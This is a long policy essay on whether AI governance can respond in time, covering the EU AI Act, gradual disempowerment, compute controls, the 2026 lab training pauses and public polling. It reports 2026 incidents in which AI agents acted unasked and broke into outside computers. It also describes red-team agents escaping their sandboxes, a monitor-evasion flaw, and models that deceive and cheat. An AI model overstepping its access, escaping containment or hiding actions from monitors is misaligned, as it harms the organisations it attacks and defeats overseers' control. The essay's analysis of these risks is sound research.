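Suppose a fault becomes irreversible after 24 months. If detecting it takes nine months, deciding on a response takes 12 and enforcing the decision takes six, the response arrives three months late. Inspectors who found the fault in three months would allow the response to arrive in time. A law that already gave an agency the power to act would do the same if it cut the decision to six months. But if the decision took 30 months, the response would be too late even if detection were instant.

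The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major power, shows how long the decision and enforcement can take.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
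| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin to apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | Original date for most rules on high-risk uses | 64 |
| December 2027 | Later date that the Commission proposed for those rules | 80 |

The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people for credit, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. It proposed an even later date, August 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery.

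Between March 2024 and March 2026, the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's best model could complete doubled about every three months. At that pace, it would double about 12 times in the 40 months that the AI Act took to go from proposal to law.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Act was not an emergency measure. The EU had to satisfy 27 governments and an elected parliament, and the delay gave people time to object. The next response should also be quicker, since the Act allows the Commission to demand information about a general-purpose model and, if necessary, restrict or recall it without a new law.

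Legislatures can move much faster after a shock. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Less than four weeks later, on 10 April, Parliament voted 119 to one to ban most semi-automatic weapons, and it gave owners another eight months, until 20 December, to hand them in. A government review had recommended banning military-style semi-automatics 22 years earlier, in 1997, but the political will had been lacking. After the attack, the cause was obvious and the remedy was familiar, which may not be true after an accident with AI.

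In his June 2026 essay on policy, Amodei compares AI and political institutions to the hobbits and the slow-moving Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. He worries that even the governments now taking action are at least a year behind. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments could then block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane.

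This would speed up decisions, because officials wouldn't need a new law for every dangerous model. But Amodei would save stricter measures for when AI looks more like nuclear material than like aeroplanes, and he warns against acting before the evidence supports it. His approach works only if that evidence appears early enough to act on.

### Whether the evidence will come in time

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that researchers can't expect to settle some of the most basic disputes about AI safety until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the figure to express how much remains unresolved and doesn't claim that it is precise. He wants developers to pause now.

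In an August interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave a technical reason for his doubts. Researchers' evidence about how well models behave comes from models that are still weaker than people in many ways, and good behaviour may not carry over to a superintelligence. Around 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers were still free of racism, but it readily wrote racist poems.

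Irving also described an experiment that tested whether debate could help a judge check claims they couldn't check alone. Two people argued about a physics question in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. The dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither debater could find the flaw. Researchers hope to supervise advanced AI by having models debate in a similar way, and Irving says they have no good solution to this problem. If he is right, a model could win such a debate and still be wrong.

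The philosopher Carissa Véliz distrusts any forecast of this kind. Interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she calls predictions guesses that reflect what the forecaster wants. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 forecasters with good records and other experts gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Véliz thinks the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth, but concludes from the wide range that we can learn little about the world from such numbers.

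That is a good reason to ignore the decimal places, but it hardly refutes Irving, who also thinks nobody can settle the question yet. The harder problem for him is that people could make the same argument against almost anything new. A few physicists once feared that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, and the only experiment that could prove them wrong was to run it. Irving's case is stronger than theirs because current models already deceive people and cheat on their tasks, but this doesn't show how a superintelligence would behave.

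The more hopeful view is that smaller incidents will give a usable warning. Airlines track failures that kill nobody, and fatal accidents have been getting rarer for decades. Amodei thinks something similar has begun with AI, because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws that the risks became hard to deny. The incidents behind this year's calls for a slowdown had a similar effect.

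An incident helps only if it comes before the disaster, governments take it seriously, and they respond in time. If the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 60%, the chance that all three happen is about 34%. Raising each to 90% would bring the combined chance to about 73%. An airline can also survive a crash and learn from it, an advantage that AI developers may lack.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a paper on studying future technologies, describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: predict a technology's consequences early, or keep the rules flexible. Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, is trying to use mathematics and small experiments to predict problems that would appear only in stronger models.

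Karnofsky (2024) argues for flexibility in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He thinks mature methods for managing AI's risks could take decades to develop, so he finds it unattractive either to stop AI until they exist or to leave it unregulated until then. He suggests that companies write safety rules the way they make software, by releasing a rough version early and improving it often. One such rule might be a promise to add particular protections if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. He would rather critics asked how often a company revises its rules than how rigorous the first draft was.

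This suits Collingridge's problem well, since a rough rule is cheap to correct and people can adopt it before they fully understand the harm. The weakness is that a company can also revise its rules downwards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A law that officials had to review every year would be harder to weaken quietly. And frequent revision is useful only while mistakes are survivable. (Karnofsky joined Anthropic the year after he published the article.)

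### Losing influence without a turning point

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way of losing control that might not involve any incident. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work and thought, voting and buying may not be enough to keep these systems serving people.

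In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most people lose that income unless somebody redistributes it. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to use AI.

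States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which is partly why many governments expanded schooling and political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on machines for its defence would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In culture, ideas that badly harm their followers have tended to die out when the communities that held them failed. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep such ideas alive by recording them and passing them to one another.

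Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to the others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, while companies that profit from automation use their growing wealth to influence both the law and the voters.

Dependence on AI could grow without a decisive moment. If an organisation hands AI 5% of its remaining human decisions every three months, after ten years people will make only about 13% of the decisions they started with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that competition could weaken human control even if people stay on the job. If teams that let AI distort their values outperform teams that don't, more and more important work will reflect values that people don't hold.

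The response-time condition is hard to meet here, even with decades available. There may be no event to detect, and the people who would have to decide on a response lose influence every year. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A ministry that uses AI for most of its work but keeps staff who could take over again is in a much better position than one that has dismissed them.

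Oil states give some idea of how a government behaves when it doesn't depend on its citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. Both countries fit a milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues also describe, in which people live comfortably while their influence shrinks. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That supports the recommendation in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* to tax AI early, while governments still need their voters.

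### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the process would leave a few people in charge rather than nobody. All income would go to the human owners of capital if AI earns no wages, and governments could tax AI's wages if it does. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. On this view, a future in which AI does what its makers intend but every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

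The objection is a reason to think humans are less likely to lose all influence, but it offers most people little reassurance. If a few dozen people made every important decision, society as a whole would still have lost its ability to choose.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing actual power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. Shareholders might likewise own an AI-run company without understanding or influencing what it does. The example has limits, because English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

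*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* complains that many critics discuss the economics in detail but avoid the parts about states and culture. The complaint has some merit here, because owners can live on capital income only if the state keeps protecting their property, and AI could influence what they want to do with the money.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since a well-designed system might make better ones. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control of her life. But handing over decisions is much safer when people can take them back, and she can usually get a second opinion or choose another surgeon next time.

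A slow problem may also be easier to solve later, when people understand it better and have stronger AI to help them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide into disempowerment without serious opposition. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology does.

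He is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth, but the success of any resistance depends on when it happens. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If a walkout would stop 60% of a company's production today but only 10% after the company automates, the workers have far more bargaining power now. The same is true of taxpayers and soldiers. If people wait, they may understand the problem better but have less power to do anything about it.

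### What makes AI hard to give up

For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion on buildings and equipment, largely for AI, compared with about $400 billion in 2025. Once a company has spent this money, its incentives change. For example, a data centre that cost $10 billion to build, lasted five years and cost $1 billion a year to run would need revenue of $3 billion a year to break even, ignoring interest. If the company expected $3.5 billion, a regulation that cost it more than $0.5 billion a year would stop it from building. After construction, closing the data centre would not recover the $10 billion, so the regulation would have to cost more than $2.5 billion a year to make the company close it.

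Expectations can add to the problem. Genus and Stirling explain Collingridge's idea of a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built power stations in case demand grew, consumers used more because supply was plentiful, and the growth then seemed to justify the forecast. AI companies that build data centres ahead of demand have a similar reason to find uses for them, such as adding AI to products whose users never asked for it.

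However, AI chips wear out or become outdated within several years, while a railway can last more than a century. Companies therefore have to keep reinvesting, which gives governments repeated chances to influence what they build next.

Many people and organisations already use AI, but often only to a limited extent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. In a McKinsey survey that year, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two-thirds said their organisations had not begun to expand its use across the company. Most of these organisations could probably still manage without AI. AI developers depend on it much more, now that it writes most of their code.

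A government could halt the training of more powerful models without taking away the AI tools that hospitals and schools already use. Investors would still object, because they paid for many of the data centres expecting stronger models.

Dependence on existing tools grows in a less visible way as people lose the skills the tools replace. A company that has stopped hiring junior programmers can cancel its AI subscription in a minute, but it would need years to train the senior programmers it no longer has.

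## Slowing AI on purpose

Capability restraint means deliberately building less capable AI than one could, or building it later. One form would be to stop training stronger models while leaving today's AI tools in place. A milder form is pacing, in which developers continue development but slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers publicly asked for pacing, and two of their companies temporarily stopped some training.

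Carlsmith bases the case for restraint on how long safety work takes. At each stage, researchers have to learn how to control the next generation of AI, and they fail if it comes too soon. Some opponents of restraint accept that such a failure could kill everyone. Carlsmith replies that their plan in that case amounts to dying. He mainly recommends that companies and governments build the means to slow down, so they can use them if the evidence gets worse. He doesn't conclude that everyone should stop now.

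### Acting alone and acting together

A single developer can use its lead over competitors to do safety research, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also leave the race. Neither option requires anyone's permission or gives anyone new powers. But developers may race harder to gain a lead long enough for safety research, and when one developer leaves, the others are as dangerous as before.

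Several developers can slow down together through an agreement, a national law or a treaty. Carlsmith is most hopeful about national law. Such a law could require a developer to submit a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that its next step is safe. The regulator would review safety cases without building AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes without making any. Companies could go on competing and keep their methods secret from one another, because only the regulator's staff would read the safety cases.

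This is much harder between countries, which have no neutral regulator above them. Suppose the United States asked an international body to approve its next model. The reviewers would need to know how the model worked, and some of them might work for China, openly or secretly. Washington would have to assume that its methods would leak and that any secret project elsewhere could then use them. A treaty could avoid this problem by forbidding stronger models outright, but Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a ban that has no procedure for allowing safe AI.

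He would rather have a series of checkpoints than a single long pause. At each new level of capability, developers would have to meet a standard before going on, and governments could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. The weakness of a single pause is that the race may resume unchanged afterward.

Carlsmith offers people who think such an effort unrealistic an example from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The comparison shows how much governments can do once they are convinced, but it is less helpful for working out how to convince them, since the Allies were responding to armies that had already crossed their borders.

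### What restraint could cost

Every year of delay postpones whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith estimates the cost from the world's death rate. About 60 million of 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He adds a 0.1% chance each year that something other than advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys civilisation. Even if superintelligence would end both dangers, he finds another year's delay worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure suits someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives. (Bostrom's model of the best launch date uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high.)

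A year of research could quite easily achieve that if the risk started at 20%, but it would be much harder if the risk started at 1%. Even a large risk falls more slowly after researchers have fixed the easiest problems. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with campaigners who want a ban to last until someone formally proves that superintelligence is safe. He expects a wise and well-coordinated world to wait several years, possibly longer.

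Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. National regulators that can halt or permit work are nothing new, but a worldwide regime might merge all advanced AI work into one project, or rely on one country that had used AI to become militarily dominant and could force everyone else to comply. Whoever controlled that project or that country's military could abuse their power. An unrestrained race could also leave one company or government with enormous power, so this risk is a stronger objection to some kinds of restraint than to restraint in general.

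Carlsmith's other main worry is that democracies would slow down while authoritarian states did not. A country with a two-year lead would have little of it left after a two-year pause, and if its rival then gained a permanent military and economic advantage, the mistake might be impossible to correct. An agreement that froze every country in place would avoid this in principle, but in practice it could still give a country that was behind more time to catch up, and perhaps access to the leader's secrets. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that this is a real trade-off.

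A government that tries to reduce one of these dangers can make the other worse. The surest way to stop an authoritarian state from exploiting a pause is to give someone the power to coerce it, but that power is what makes the first danger serious.

### Computing power as a lever

Most proposals for enforcing restraint start with computing power, because governments can hardly track ideas across borders but can find large data centres and the few companies behind the most advanced chips. These companies include TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines TSMC uses.

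Inspectors could visit data centres, as they visit nuclear sites. Manufacturers could also make chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips or measure how much computation they do. None of this helps if a country throws the inspectors out, so Carlsmith thinks countries may have to back an agreement with the threat of a cyberattack or an air strike. Countries might even build their approved data centres in places where the other parties could easily destroy them.

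Controlling chips doesn't control what people learn to do with them. According to an estimate from 2024 that Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Suppose the leading developers pause and a secret project has a share *s* of their computing power. If *h* is the number of months it takes for the requirement to halve, the project catches up after

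months = h × log₂(1/s)

| Secret project's share of computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

The formula assumes that the secret project improves its methods as fast as the whole world did before the pause. The project would have fewer researchers and few chips for experiments, which would slow it down. But AI now does much of the research, so progress could be faster than it was in 2024. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on computing power as methods improve. With a halving time of eight months, a limit of 100 units would have to fall to 12.5 after two years, and it would start to cover harmless uses of AI.

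They could also look for secret research. But ruling out forbidden work on algorithms worldwide would take surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than chip inspections. He guesses that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for a few years, but he doubts they could do so for decades. The first few years would be the most valuable for safety research, if he is right that the easiest problems get solved first.

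### What chip controls have changed

The United States already restricts access to computing power, though it does so against a rival and without any agreement. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

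The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to the overseas chips. The rule allows for licences, so the actual delay may be shorter. Still, this forecast is some of the most direct evidence that a government can affect when a frontier model appears.

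Slowing Moonshot doesn't slow AI as a whole unless the leading companies also slow down. Chip controls lengthen the American lead, and American companies could use the extra months to work on safety or to stay further ahead. The controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own advanced chips, and if it succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to slow Chinese companies by restricting their chip supply.

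Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety without loosening export controls. China may well see the controls as a reason not to cooperate, but they could also give it a reason to negotiate, since a country that is falling behind has more to gain from an agreement that slows everyone down.

### The pauses of August and September

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies acted in ways nobody had asked for, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's first response. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement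 learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much the pause cost. It estimated that ongoing monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't charge its customers for the monitoring. Investigating the most serious incident was a separate expense, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for it had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

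Not all of OpenAI's rivals joined its pause. Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with an acceleration at Meta. About two weeks later, Anthropic did pause some of its training, as *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September.

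OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again that month. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), and said it expected to need further pauses as AI developed. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

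Those repairs are good evidence that a short pause can achieve something. But they were repairs to safeguards, and 11 days is very little time to learn why a model tries to get past them. Outsiders also had to take much of this on trust. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that tests AI, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

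Even the start of the second pause is hard to date. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing some of the incidents on Friday 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said it resumed training 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start around 20 September.

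### Amodei's plan and the replies

A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, so Amodei wants everyone to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes three steps, not strictly in order: putting outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, coordinating among democratic countries, and seeking coordination with authoritarian states, though he accepts that their compliance would be hard to verify.

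The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. They would report incidents, examine the training process as well as the finished model, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. This would let developers tell whether the others were keeping a pacing agreement. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

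The same day, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and hinted that they might soon reach a joint agreement to slow down, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026). He also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, partly because of the safety work required. Anthropic kept its plans for a share sale. Elon Musk also backed Amodei and, according to Alberto, so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

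Governments were less willing. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that those who wanted it to were trying to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. Xi Jinping also rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto. But when the two presidents met in late September, Trump agreed to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate safety efforts, the Los Angeles Times reported. The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

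A hotline between two governments could let one learn sooner of an AI accident in the other's country, but it doesn't slow AI development. It also helps only if the government with the accident is willing to call. The Soviet Union hid the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and a state that loses control of its most advanced AI may be embarrassed enough to hide that too.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September is one page long. According to IANS, it calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with chemical or biological weapons or might break into computers. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes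 sure the problems get fixed.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. They would help with pacing only indirectly, by making someone inside or outside the company more likely to notice a reason to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chip-maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

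The text says it may make sense to turn these measures into law later. In November, Amodei outlined what such a law might contain. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced AI more generally. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

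### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

A speed limit needs a speedometer. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

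(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For example, a model that gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so an agreement could forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity until they had met a safety standard.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached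 the limit could use it to keep improving its model. That last objection is particularly awkward for OpenAI because reinforcement learning is the stage of training it stopped in both of its pauses.

A better measure of AI capability might combine many tests, but developers can train for any test they know about, and secret tests need a trusted body to run them. Compliance with a limit on computing power is easier to check and harder to fake, though the limit steadily becomes less effective as better methods let developers do more with the same computing power.

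Also on 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the two most important countries, the United States and China. But the proposal doesn't limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it develops, and because the G20 works by consensus, it will struggle to add a limit that both countries' presidents have rejected.

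### How much time a waiting period adds

Governments could avoid measuring capability by requiring developers to wait a fixed number of days between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. Outside evaluators would run tests during the wait. The table shows the effect for three lengths of wait.

| Wait after each model | Added over ten generations | Most generations possible in a year |
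|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.6 months | 26 |
| 42 days | 13.8 months | 8.7 |
| 75 days | 24.7 months | 4.9 |

Ten waits of 75 days would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but ten waits of 14 days would add up to less than half a year, and each might be too short for researchers to finish a serious study.

The effect also depends on how fast AI is advancing. If each generation takes six months to build, ten of them take 60 months, and a 75-day wait for each one adds about 40%. If AI gets so good at research that a generation takes one month, the same waits turn ten months into almost 35. A waiting period therefore slows progress much more during a takeoff, when people most need the time. Developers who obeyed the rule could build at most four or five generations a year, however quickly AI could design its successor.

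These totals assume that developers can't do other useful work during the wait. If they could use 60 of the 75 days to prepare the next training run, each wait would delay them by only 15 days, and ten would add about five months. Developers could also reduce the number of waits by making each generation a bigger step, or by improving a model continuously and never declaring it finished. The rule would therefore have to define a new generation by something hard to hide, such as the computing power used since the last set of tests.

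A waiting period can't stop a spy from copying a model in the meantime, or a company in another country from ignoring the rule. It also can't make anyone act on the test results. If evaluators find on day 70 that a model deceives them, and nobody has the power to extend the wait, the developer can go ahead when it ends on day 75.

### Critics of pacing

Some critics think pacing mainly serves the companies that are already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit his own business. Audits and monitoring take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If they cost $50 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on them, while one with $100 million spends half. A slowdown that everyone joins also tends to preserve the current ranking, and Amodei presents it as a way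 to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Rules that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most small companies, but they would apply to a challenger just as it caught up with the leaders. Because of the same risk to competition, the law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and governments would have to make an exception carefully. However, a desire to protect their position would explain the companies' conduct only in part. OpenAI stopped training in August without any agreement, while Meta was speeding up, and a company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to start that way.

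Others doubt that anyone can enforce pacing, or even recognise it. Two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and outside testers were already comparing them with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. The releases are consistent with his proposal, because he had written that progress would still seem fast. But if two companies can release record-breaking models in the same month when only one of them is pacing itself, customers can't tell which one it is.

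Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, thinks the pacing Amodei describes is far too little. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety, which encourages others to race too, and that its example remains "woefully inadequate". He also wants to know whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Such a pause would remove the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, which is one of Amodei's stated objections to pausing, but he also objects that it would hold back AI's benefits.

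Mowshowitz supports the proposed risk reports and audits but doubts that they would have any force. A company could write a report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and has a separate one of its own. The large developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless somebody can act on a bad result.

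He thinks highly of the commitment that Anthropic, and then OpenAI, made to let evaluators work inside the companies. But he reports that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and find the arrangement expensive and inconvenient. Carlsmith expects the same obstacle between the United States and China, where the secrets would be matters of national security and the inspectors might work for the other side.

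## Who decides on society's behalf

In 2026 a handful of executives and two presidents made most of the decisions about the pace of AI. Society as a whole did not make those decisions, though they affect everyone. Executives also decide whether to let outside evaluators into their companies, and they can change their minds.

A society has collective agency over a technology if people can form a view about it, their view reaches those with the power to act, and they can hold those in power accountable for ignoring it. Suppose a town is planning a new road. To have collective agency, the residents must be able to read the plans, tell the council what they think and vote out councillors who ignore them. Collective agency doesn't guarantee a wise decision or mean that the majority always gets its way.

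### What Americans want

Most of the detailed surveys on the pace of AI come from the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in late September, 64% chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

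Few people want to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, which began a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People who hold both views would have to give up one of them if China refused to slow down and began to catch up.

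In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Requiring buy-in would give the public a veto, but the statement doesn't explain how much support would be enough or which country's public has to give it.

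The Future of Life Institute released the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, whose results appear in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Yet 67% expected somebody to develop it, so at least 31% must have held both views. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complains in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that AI developers never asked humanity for permission. He adds that the institute did ask, and that people found the race to superintelligence unacceptable, but the poll covered only Americans.

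### How wording changes the answers

The institute's poll described superhuman AI before asking about it. Respondents read that it would far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task, and that many researchers thought it could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. A different description might have produced different answers, though people can hardly judge an unfamiliar technology without some description.

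Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Among people in the poll who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both. In an Ipsos survey from March 2026, listed by Public Citizen, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so both campaigners for a pause and companies selling chatbots could cite the survey.

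A forced choice can produce a larger majority. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll offered no option for people who were content with the present pace.

The options offered affect the answers just as much when pollsters ask who should be in charge. The technology industry came first in the Fox poll, with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). But it led only because the 61% who chose some part of government were split among three options. When Bryson Gillette also offered scientific organisations and regulatory agencies, technology companies came fourth.

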